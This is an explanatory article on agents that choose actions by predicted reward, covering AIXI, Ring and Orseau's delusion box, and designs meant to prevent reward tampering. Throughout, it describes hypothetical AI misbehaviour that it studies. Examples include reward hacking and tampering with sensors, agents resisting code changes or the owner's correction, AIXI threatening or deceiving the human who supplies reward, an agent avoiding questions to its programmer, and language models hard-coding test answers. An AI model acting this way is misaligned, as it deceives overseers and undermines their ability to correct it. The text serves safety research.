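# Choosing actions by predicted reward, and the risks of doing so

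## What it means to choose actions by predicted reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for tasks that require a series of decisions. A program acts, receives a numerical score for how well it is doing, and over many rounds changes its behaviour to raise that score. Researchers have used these methods to build programs that play Go and StarCraft, to control robots and, more recently, to train the large language models behind chatbots.

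Some of these programs do more than adjust to past scores. They learn to predict the results of each available action, including the score, and then take the action with the best forecast. The purest case is AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter introduced in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). The design is appealing because, if the score measures what the designers want, an agent that is good at predicting and raising it will be good at giving them what they want. But the score is only a stand-in for a goal such as a clean floor or a useful answer, and an agent that predicts well is also well placed to find actions that raise the score without advancing the goal.

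### The parts of the agent

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent takes an action, such as turning a wheel or printing a word, and gets back an observation, which is whatever its sensors or inputs pick up. An observation usually shows only part of the environment. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so a view of a door could come from many different places. The history is the full record of what the agent has done and received so far.

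Along with the observation, the agent receives a reward signal, a number rating how well it is doing. In a video game, this may be the score. For a language model, it comes from a grader, which is whatever process scores the model's outputs. The grader is often a reward model, a second network trained on human or other judgements to predict how an output would be rated.

A policy is the rule that maps the history to the next action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A world model is a learned predictor of what the agent will observe next, given its actions. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given situation. Planning means comparing imagined courses of action and taking the one that scores best.

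Textbooks are not consistent about where the reward comes from. In Murphy's opening diagram, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal. A few pages later, in the field's standard formal model (the Markov decision process), the environment sends the reward to the agent. The choice makes little difference for most engineering purposes, but it matters a great deal once an agent can predict and affect the mechanism that produces the reward.

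### The selection rule

In symbols, an agent that chooses by predicted reward follows the rule

aₜ = argmaxₐ Eₘ[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | hₜ, a ]

Here hₜ is the history up to step t, a is a candidate action, and rₜ, rₜ₊₁ and so on are the rewards that would follow. Eₘ averages the sum of these rewards over possible futures, weighting each future by the probability that the agent's learned predictor m gives it. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest average. Calculating this average also requires an assumption about later actions, normally that the agent will keep choosing by the same rule.

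The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a slight reason to reach the reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

No real system can average over every possible future. A planning agent typically runs its world model forward a limited number of steps for each candidate action, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the value function to estimate the reward after that. Q-learning also chooses actions by predicted reward, but without a world model. It directly learns the total reward to expect from each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Most learning agents occasionally try a random action, because otherwise they would never discover which actions they had rated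 too low.

The agent chooses actions using its own prediction of reward, which can be wrong. It will pass over an action that would lead to enormous reward if nothing in its experience allows it to predict that reward. Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, includes this limitation in the definition of a model-based agent, which cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical cases and learns about it only by seeing it in operation.

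The rule also has no term for why a reward arrives. rₜ is the number received, so the sum is the same whether that number came from a clean floor or from somebody editing it.

### Three roles of reward

Much confusion in this field comes from the use of one word for three different things.

In the rule above, the agent predicts reward and acts to maximise it. The reward signal is an event in the world, and it has causes. A sensor, a program and perhaps a person with a button convert the state of the room into the number that the agent receives. If the agent's actions can affect any of these, a good enough predictor will take that into account.

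Reward can instead be a function that the agent applies to the states it imagines. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) show that the two designs differ by a single index. R(Sₜ; Θ) is the reward that a reward function with settings Θ gives to the state Sₜ. An agent that forecasts its signal adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so each future state is scored by the function in place at that time. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation, is to add up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where k is the moment of planning, so the function in place now scores every future state. If the agent could rewrite its reward function tomorrow so that everything earns the maximum, doing so would increase the sum with Θₜ but add nothing to the sum with Θₖ, because that sum never uses the rewritten function.

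Reward can also serve as a training signal. The learning algorithm uses it to change the policy's weights, and the policy itself need not predict it. Policy-gradient methods run the policy, record which actions came before high reward, and shift the weights to make those actions more probable in similar situations. After training, the network can keep mapping inputs to actions without any reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to try to remove its associations. For example, a person might press a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the trash going in. This doesn't settle whether the network ever comes to represent the button, let alone aim at it. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods of this kind.

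One system can combine the roles. In the agent that Byrnes describes, past rewards train a predictor of reward, and the agent then plans with that predictor. What the agent pursues depends on what the predictor has learned to track. If a camera reading and the state of the floor have always matched, a predictor that tracks the reading and one that tracks the floor fit the data equally well. Their predictions will differ only when the agent considers a plan that would make the reading and the floor disagree.

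### A cleaning robot with three plans

The standard example is a fictional office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it might close its eyes or cover the messes with something opaque. It might make new messes if it is instead rewarded for each one it cleans up.

This variant and its numbers are invented. A household robot's reward is the share of the floor that its camera shows as clean. The owner wants the dirt gone, so "true cleanliness" is the share of the dirt that has been removed from the room. The robot has an accurate world model and is considering three plans. Under plan A, it cleans. Under plan B, it picks up a fifth of the dirt and pushes the rest under the sofa. Under plan C, it picks up a fifth of the dirt, then mounts a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera.

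| Plan | Predicted observed reward (what the camera will show) | Share of the predicted floor with no visible dirt | True cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: push dirt under the sofa | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| C: put a picture before the camera | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A robot that maximises predicted observed reward chooses C, because it correctly predicts that the camera will show a spotless floor and that the reward will be 1.00.

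Suppose the robot now uses reward as a function on imagined states. It predicts the state of the room under each plan and scores the predicted room by "share of floor with no visible dirt". C drops to 0.20 because the floor behind the picture is still dirty, and the robot chooses B. It would choose A only if it scored the predicted room by the measure the owner had in mind.

If the robot had applied its present reward function to the predicted camera image instead of the predicted room, C would have scored 1.00 again, because the function's input would have been the false picture. Holding the reward function fixed protects against a rewritten function, but protecting against a false picture also requires the agent to judge what it believes about the room rather than what its camera will show.

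### Gaming a proxy and tampering with the signal

"Share of floor with no visible dirt" is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal that can diverge from it. Designers use proxies because the goal itself is seldom measurable. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot's success may normally be proportional to how much bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Proxies also go wrong because people build their theories of how to achieve the goal into them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it.

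Plans B and C are both reward hacking, which here means getting high observed reward by any route that doesn't achieve the intended goal. Examples in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include a robot that triggers a sensor without doing its task and a language model that writes at length because its reward model associates length with quality.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The robot's proxy does not meet this definition, because the move from A to B raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers true cleanliness by 0.70. The paper proves that, across all policies, including those that choose partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of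 them is constant, giving the same reward whatever happens. Because the theorem covers every possible policy, including many that no training run would reach, it does not predict hacking in any particular system. It does rule out a proxy that is both informative and safe under any amount of optimisation.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as hacking if it earns less true reward than a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. In its traffic example, the true reward is the negative of total commute time, so a policy hacks the proxy if it leads to a longer total commute time than typical human driving. This fits the everyday sense that hacking makes things worse than they were, but it also makes what counts as hacking depend on the base policy. B and C would both count as hacking if an ordinary robot achieved a true cleanliness of 0.60, but neither would if it achieved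 only 0.10, even with plan A available.

Plan B games the proxy. The camera works as intended and shows the visible floor correctly, but the fault is in what the designers chose to measure. Plan C is reward tampering, a form of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. The robot could also tamper by altering the program that turns images into a score. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes another case, in which the agent finds the memory address that holds the reward and writes in the highest possible value. The older name for such behaviour is wireheading, after experiments in which researchers put electrodes into rodents' brains to stimulate "reward" directly.

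The line between gaming and tampering is less clear than the names suggest. Everitt and colleagues don't count gaming a reward function as tampering, yet they describe tampering with the function's input as one kind of gaming. Their test is whether the agent changes the relation between the features that matter and the information reaching the reward function beyond the range the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera sees but stays within that range, while one that puts a picture over the lens does not. Amodei and colleagues' robot, which covers messes with opaque material, could go either way, and arguably so could a robot that covers them with a sofa. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better measure of cleanliness would deal with plan B, but if the robot maximises whatever number it receives, a picture that satisfies the better measure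 will work as well as one that satisfied the old measure.

### Two separate questions

The robot described so far selects plans by predicted reward because we assumed that it does. We can't assume this of real systems, which are produced by training. Suppose engineers train a robot on the camera-based reward in thousands of rooms with no sofas and no pictures, so that cleaning is the only way to get a high score. Training might produce a network that predicts the camera score and maximises it. It might equally produce a network that makes the robot head for dirt and pick it up, without predicting any score. The training records would look the same for both networks.

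Turner proposes a test to tell them apart. A "reward optimizer", in the essay's sense, reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For the robot, the test is a choice between plan C with the scoring program running and plan A with the program switched off. The test depends only on choices, so an agent can count as a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward.

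Mathematics and small simulations can tell us much about how an agent designed to select actions by predicted reward would behave. Whether training on reward produces such an agent is a separate question, about what learning does to a network. This question has become pressing for language models, which researchers describe as reward-seeking when they act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers.

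A proof that an ideal reward-maximiser would choose the picture does not show whether any trained network is such a maximiser, and a trained network's cheating does not prove that it is one. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from cheating on a task that a user has set, as when a model writes the expected answers to a program's tests into its code. The post points out that a model can learn to cheat on tasks even if the reward it trained on was accurate.

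## The theory of reward-maximising agents, 1990 to 2011

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and gave the rats a bar that switched on the current. The rats pushed the bar repeatedly. The word "wireheading" comes from this experiment, which Everitt and colleagues cite as a real case of reward tampering.

The rats may have pushed the bar because earlier pushes had strengthened the habit, or because they expected the current and wanted it. The experiment does not show which. An agent that selects actions by predicted reward resembles a rat that pushes for the second reason. By 2011, researchers had worked out in some detail what such an agent would do if it could trigger its own reward directly.

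### Early designs with a learned model

Two designs from 1990 combined a learned world model with control by reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Making the World Differentiable* described a neural network, the controller, that chose actions, and a second network that learned to predict the controller's future inputs, including a signal for pleasure or pain. Because the predictor was also a neural network, the learning algorithm could trace a predicted reward back through it to calculate how to change the controller's weights to increase that reward.

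Richard Sutton's Dyna agent learned from each real step, recorded in its model what had followed, and then practised on imagined steps that the model generated. It applied the same learning rule to real and imagined steps, so it could improve its choices before taking the next real action. Sutton (2022) proposed that psychology, economics, control theory and neuroscience share much the same picture of a decision maker, with parts for perception, decision-making, internal evaluation and a world model.

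In both designs, reward was one more quantity for the model to predict. But neither agent could learn an arbitrary environment, and neither design included a theory of what the best possible agent of this kind would do.

### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter supplied that account by ignoring how much computation the agent would need. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) describes the agent now known as AIXI, though it uses the name AIξ and calls reward "credit". The construction has four steps.

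AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The environment could be a maze, a chess opponent or a city. AIXI considers every such program and assumes only that one of them describes the true environment.

Next, it gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program starts with four times the weight of a 12-bit one. Hutter took this numerical version of Occam's razor from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964.

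As the history grows, AIXI discards every program that would have produced different observations or rewards given the same actions. The remaining programs keep their relative weights, and AIXI uses their weighted forecasts as its world model.

Finally, AIXI looks n steps ahead and picks an action by alternating between two operations. It takes an average wherever the environment moves and a maximum wherever the agent moves:

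aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(xₜ₊₁) … max(aₜ₊ₙ) Σ(xₜ₊ₙ) [rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here xₜ is the input at step t, made up of an observation and the reward rₜ. The last sum runs over every program q that fits both the real history and the imagined continuation, so each continuation counts in proportion to the weight of the programs that would produce it. The maximum signs inside the formula mean that AIXI evaluates each action on the assumption that it will choose well later, using whatever it will have learned by then.

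Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit what AIXI has observed, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so that AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. It has two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, while the right button gives nothing under the shorter program and 1 under the longer. With one step left, AIXI presses the left button, because it expects only 0.2 from the right. With ten steps left, pressing left every time would give a total of 5. Pressing right once would reveal which program is true, and AIXI could then use the better button for the other nine steps. The expected total from that plan is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6, so AIXI tries the right button, even though curiosity was not programmed into it. Trying the right button first has the higher expected total whenever more than four steps remain.

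### What AIXI can and cannot learn

Hutter proved that AIXI's forecasts improve quickly. If the shortest program for the true environment is K bits long, the expected squared errors of AIXI's forecasts add up to at most K × ln 2, however long the agent runs. If K is 1,000, the total is at most 693, so the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

This guarantee covers only the actions that AIXI takes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) points out that good forecasts for those actions do not imply good forecasts for the alternatives. One of its examples involves two possible worlds. In one, a first action of 1 leads to maximum reward forever and a first action of 0 leads to none. In the other, the results are reversed. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot be sure of doing well, because it cannot recover from a wrong first action.

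AIXI has a weaker property called Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter also argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he presented this universal optimality as a claim to be made precise and supported rather than as a theorem.

The number of steps AIXI looks ahead must also be chosen carefully. Hutter describes an agent that can earn a holiday of l days by first working for √l days, and that receives reward only on holiday. If the agent has a known, finite lifetime, it works for a while and then rests. With no final day, it can always earn a much longer holiday by working a little longer, so it never stops working and never receives any reward.

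### From AIXI to MC-AIXI

No computer can run AIXI. To weigh the programs, a computer would have to identify those that reproduce AIXI's history, and there is no general method for determining whether a running program will ever print its next output. A computer's estimates can converge on AIXI's values, but only with unlimited time.

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only policies up to length l that take at most time t per step. Each policy must estimate its expected reward and come with a proof that the estimate is never too high. At each step, AIXItl follows the policy with the highest estimate. Its computation time per step is on the order of t × 2^l, which for policies of 100 bits is about 10³⁰ times t. Checking the proofs adds an enormous set-up time.

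Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built a version of AIXI that ran on an ordinary workstation. They replaced the set of all programs with a mixture of prediction trees, which forecast the next bit of input from a limited number of recent bits. Their agent sampled a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures instead of examining every one, and spent most of its computation on the promising ones.

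They tested this agent, MC-AIXI, on nine small problems without telling it the rules. Given enough experience and search, it came close to the best possible score on the eight whose optimum was known. It needed about 5,000 steps for a four-cell maze, 500,000 for noughts and crosses, and 5 million for a three-card form of poker. Looking several steps ahead made the most difference in a game with a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent could hear the tiger only while sitting but had to stand to open a door. It averaged 3.97 points per step in this game, compared with −0.97 for a simpler planner with the same learned model.

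The ninth problem was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the method to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make the agent take random actions while it learned, because calculating the long-term value of exploration would have taken too much computation.

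*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) later defined an agent that doesn't need AIXI's exhaustive search. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated total reward, and learns to predict its own later actions instead of searching through them. The paper proves that, under some technical assumptions, the agent's performance converges to AIXI's.

The MC-AIXI experiments showed that the AIXI recipe could produce working agents, but they could not test whether those agents would tamper with their reward. In Pacman, each input consisted of 16 bits of observation and 8 bits of reward, and the agent could affect the reward bits only by playing the game.

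In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. Hibbard (2014) also traces this point to Hutter's 2005 book. If there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack into the reward feedback directly. Hutter expected that it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term, and he compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs. The comparison works only if tampering harms the agent, so an AIXI that could set its own reward and still look after itself would not have this reason to hold back.

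### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) builds this opportunity into the environment. It splits the world into an inner environment, where ordinary events happen, and a "delusion box" between that environment and the agent's inputs. One part of each action acts on the inner environment. The other part is a program for the box, which converts the true observation into the one the agent receives. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the box's program.

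The picture in front of the cleaning robot's camera is a crude delusion box. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat's bar, because in both cases an action raises the reward directly.

Reward in this model runs from 0 to 1 and arrives as part of the observation. A reward-maximising agent can therefore program the box to replace the reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone. Ring and Orseau worked out when it would do so by comparing two values. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a delusion box, and let r̄ be the reward it expects if a box exists but it does not use it. With value measured as reward per step, the bounds are:

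value of using the box > p × 1

value of not using the box < p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p(1 − r̄)

The first bound assumes the worst case for trying the box, in which the agent gets 1 if the box exists and nothing if it doesn't. The second assumes the best case for honest behaviour, in which the agent gets its usual r̄ if the box exists and a perfect score if it doesn't.

The agent certainly prefers the box once the first bound reaches the second. Setting p greater than 1 − p(1 − r̄) gives p(2 − r̄) > 1, or

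p > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 for honest work has a threshold of 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A higher expected reward for honest work therefore raises the threshold, but the threshold stays below 1 unless the agent expects a perfect reward.

The agent will try to use the box by these points at the latest, and may well do so earlier. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 whether or not a box exists, and that trying to use a box that isn't there still earns 0.4. The attempt is then worth p + 0.4(1 − p), which exceeds 0.5 once p passes about 0.17.

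### Agents that want something other than reward

Ring and Orseau gave the same box to three other agents to see whether the problem was specific to reward. All three choose actions as AIXI does, but each adds up a different quantity instead of reward.

The goal-seeking agent gets one unit of value, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves that value. This agent also uses the box, programming it to display the shortest series of observations that would count as success. If the real goal takes 10 steps and a convincing fake takes 3, the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that a box exists is above 2^(3−10), which is less than 1%.

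The prediction-seeking agent gets value for each input it predicts correctly. The real world is complicated and the agent keeps predicting it wrongly, so it programs the box to produce a stream of identical symbols, which is easy to predict. It can do this before it understands much about the world outside, because it makes fewer mistakes in learning that some box exists than in learning exactly which environment it is in.

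The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. A display that it programmed itself reveals nothing further about the inner environment, so the agent has to let the true observations through to learn more. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows the true environment, will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

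They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Its advantage, which Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* emphasises, is that nobody has to give it rewards. This is also a serious limitation for anyone who wants the agent to do work. It would investigate a dirty floor as long as there was something to discover, and it has no reason to prefer a clean one.

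The reward maximiser can use the box and still observe the world, because it needs to change only one number, its reward. The other two agents that use the box, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, have to replace their observations, so they can't observe the world while the fake is running. Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser's behaviour to human drug use, but note that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. This undercuts Hutter's expectation that AIXI would resist tampering because tampering would be bad for it in the long run.

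### Why the reward maximiser guards its code

Nothing in the setup so far can change the agent. Ring and Orseau then placed its program inside the inner environment, where other things could read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the program. At each step, the agent chooses an action, a program for the delusion box and a proposed next version of its own code, but the environment determines which code it gets.

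For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which receives a value of 1 at every step on which its code is still the original, and 0 otherwise.

Their argument covers a special case with only two possible programs, the original reward maximiser and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the delusion box output 0. While the original code is running, the agent can program the box to give a reward of 1 on every step. If something replaces the code with the simpleton, the reward falls to 0. The agent therefore receives 1 on exactly the steps when its code is intact, which is how the survival agent defines value. The two agents also look equally far ahead, so their best actions are the same.

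In this setting, the box supplies the reward, and the agent only has to plan how to keep the arrangement going. It still receives the true observations, so it can watch for threats. If the cleaning robot were such an agent, it would have reason to stop its owner from taking down the picture or installing new software, even though nobody had rewarded it for protecting itself.

The goal of surviving can discourage an agent from exploring. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that responds to a certain action by deleting the survival agent's code for one step and then restoring it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the environment later becomes harmless.

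Mortality affects the other agents differently. The goal-seeker may look for a safe place to fake reaching its goal, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it might protect itself by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may also pursue the real goal if that is less dangerous. The prediction-seeker faces a worse conflict, because it needs information about threats to survive but makes prediction errors whenever it looks. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, since a simpleton learns nothing, but it must keep exploring as well, because staying intact does not by itself bring it knowledge.

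### Dewey's argument about the goal itself

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, raised a similar worry without using a delusion box. A reward-maximising agent's goal is, by construction, to maximise expected reward. Designers can try to arrange for reward to come only when the agent does what people want. If they succeed, the agent will do what people want, but as a means of getting reward. If it becomes capable enough to find another way to get the same reward, its goal gives it no reason to prefer the original way.

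Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), illustrates the point with a man called Bob, who rewards AIXI by pressing a button. AIXI might further Bob's aims, but it might also threaten him, deceive him or find somebody else to press the button. If a small device calculates the reward, AIXI might reprogram the device. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same choice between working out what the person with the button wants and taking control of the button, and concludes that taking control earns more reward.

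For an agent built to maximise reward, the premise about its goal is true by definition, but it is uncertain whether the agent will have a better way to get reward than doing its job. A weak agent that can influence Bob only by being useful will be useful, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do with more options.

Dewey proposed replacing reward maximisers with agents that learn what to value, treating what they observe as evidence about an unknown utility function. A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to each possible outcome or history. Having one does not by itself distinguish an agent from a reward maximiser. As Heinisch notes, anyone can turn a reward maximiser into a utility maximiser by defining utility as the reward received. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker also has a utility function, but it still uses the box because that function depends only on observations.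 Because it matters which facts the function depends on, Hibbard proposed utility functions defined on the agent's model of the world.

### How far the assumptions reach

Ring and Orseau's threshold depends on the probability the agent assigns to a delusion box existing. They assume, rather than derive, that the agent has explored enough for this probability to be as high as their argument requires. This is a substantial assumption, because AIXI's forecasts are reliable only for actions it takes, and it may never take the action that would reveal the box.

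Whether it does so depends on how much it could lose by finding out. Consider an agent that gets a reward of 0.9 per step honestly and sees a 1% chance that an untried command controls a delusion box, which would give it 1 per step. If a failed test loses it one step's reward, testing first has an expected value of 0.01n + 0.99 × 0.9 × (n − 1) over n steps, compared with 0.9n for never testing. Testing is better when n is greater than 891, so an agent that looks thousands of steps ahead would do it. But if a failed test could destroy the agent or end its rewards for good, even a very far-sighted agent might not try the command.

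The agent may not need to experiment if it can reason about how its rewards arise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with no chance to tamper during training could later work out which mechanism had delivered its past rewards, and reinterpret them as coming from that mechanism. It compares this to training a bear cub with fish, which can stop working when the grown bear realises that it is strong enough to take the fish. A 2022 argument about the ambiguity of reward data developed this possibility more formally.

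A second assumption is that the agent can alter its own inputs. Ring and Orseau defend it by arguing that any agent in the real world will have a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings. That is plausible for a robot with a camera, but their box is unusually convenient because it always works, delivers the maximum reward, and hides its program from the inner environment. A box that could deliver only 0.8 would be useless to an agent already earning 0.9 without it. A box that people could see and disconnect would also be worth less, unless the agent could stop them.

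Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, with proofs only where possible. The threshold follows from the two bounds by simple algebra, so it holds if they do. The equivalence with survival covers only an optimal agent that already knows its environment and has just two possible programs. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way, but they don't prove it.

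Later work has sometimes treated the matter as more settled. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter still considered it likely that AIXI would not hack its reward, but referred readers to Ring and Orseau for the opposing case. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which Hutter co-wrote, cited Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" and gave this as the reason AIXI cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

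AIXI also differs from any agent that has a body to protect, because its formula places the agent outside its environment, exchanging messages with it. Heinisch points out that since AIXI is not computable, none of the programs it considers can contain AIXI itself. Ring and Orseau had to alter the formula to let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and their survival result applies to the altered agent. The original AIXI might have difficulty predicting how its actions would affect its own hardware, so it could break the machine it was running on while trying to control the reward mechanism.

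## Changing what the agent maximises, 2007 to 2021

Designers could try to keep an agent away from its reward mechanism by encrypting or isolating it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such barriers to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get round most of them. The alternative is to change the quantity the agent maximises so that tampering doesn't increase it.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

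Schmidhuber encountered the problem while designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own source code, including the part that calculates reward. His solution, in a 2007 paper, was current-reward-function optimisation. The program uses its current reward function to score every future it predicts, so it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards.

This design requires the program to run its reward function on states it has only imagined. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this query access in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, and they believe most model-based algorithms could be converted to use it relatively easily. Byrnes's model-based agent has no such access, so it would have to rely on a learned copy of the reward function, along with any errors in it.

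Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in a gridworld, a small simulated world of square tiles. They borrowed a mechanism from the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the player can push the words that state the rules. The starting rule rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks counted instead, and then collected rocks. The redesigned agent left the word alone, and it received less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds.

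The redesigned agent in this test used learned value functions rather than planning. It learned one for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and followed whichever one matched the current rule. This was possible because the experimenters knew in advance every quantity a rule could involve.

### Utility functions on a model of the world

Holding the reward function fixed does not help if the function's input is false, as with the cleaning robot that puts a picture in front of its camera. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) addressed this by calculating utility from the agent's internal model of its environment, so that observations matter only as evidence about the state of the world.

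Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave a short formal version of Hibbard's argument. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and the condition of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(š | a) u(š)

where š is an inner state, B(š | a) is the probability that the action leads to it, and u(š) is its utility. The condition of the sensors does not appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by altering them. Everitt and Hutter also proved an approximate version. If altering the sensors can change the utility of a state by at most ε, it can change the value of an action by at most ε.

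Making utility depend on the state of the world isn't enough, because the sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter point out that the original problem returns if the utility function equals the reward the sensor reports.

The main drawback of Hibbard's approach is that somebody has to write the utility function, which is easy for chess but hard for a goal like making people happy. The function must also take the agent's internal representation of the world as its input, and in a neural network the designers may not know what that representation means.

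### Reward as evidence

Dewey's value learners learn a utility function from evidence, so nobody has to write one. But an agent that learns its values may be able to influence what it learns. *Cake, or death!*, an online essay named after a comedy sketch, gives an example of how this can go wrong. An agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that awards a point for each cake it gives somebody and one that awards a point for each death. It can produce one cake or three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask its programmer which is better, and asking loses it no points.

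If the agent judges all outcomes by its present mixture of the two functions, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Without asking, the agent would choose the deaths and expect 1.5. Asking would lower its expectation to (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, because the programmer is equally likely to give either answer, so the agent doesn't ask.

An agent that judges each outcome by the utility function it will hold at the time does better at first. Asking is now worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so it asks. But if it works out beforehand that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1 while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question and produces three deaths. The essay's remedy is to require that no action change the agent's probabilities for the utility functions in a direction the agent can predict. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes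 the underlying conflict as one between learning future values and following current ones.

Everitt and Hutter built this requirement into a design called value reinforcement learning. The agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, and it keeps two sets of probabilities. B(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r in state s, allowing for any tampering. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. From C the agent can also calculate C(r | s), the probability that state s deserves reward r. When a reward arrives, the agent rules out every candidate function that gives the state a different value. The value of an action is the utility it expects after this learning:

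V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

The sum runs over states, rewards and utility functions.

With this formula alone, the agent still maximises expected reward. After receiving reward r in state s, it considers only utility functions that give s the value r possible. Its estimate of the state's utility therefore always equals the reward it received, so V(a) equals the expected reward. If the agent fixes its sensor at 1, it will conclude that it has reached a state worth 1.

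Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions that satisfy a consistency condition. In every state that might result from the action, B(r | s) must equal C(r | s) for every reward r. In other words, the chance of receiving a given reward must match the chance that the state deserves it. The agent's expected belief after the reward then equals its belief beforehand, and the formula reduces to

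V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The reward is no longer part of what the agent maximises, so the agent has no incentive to fake it. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

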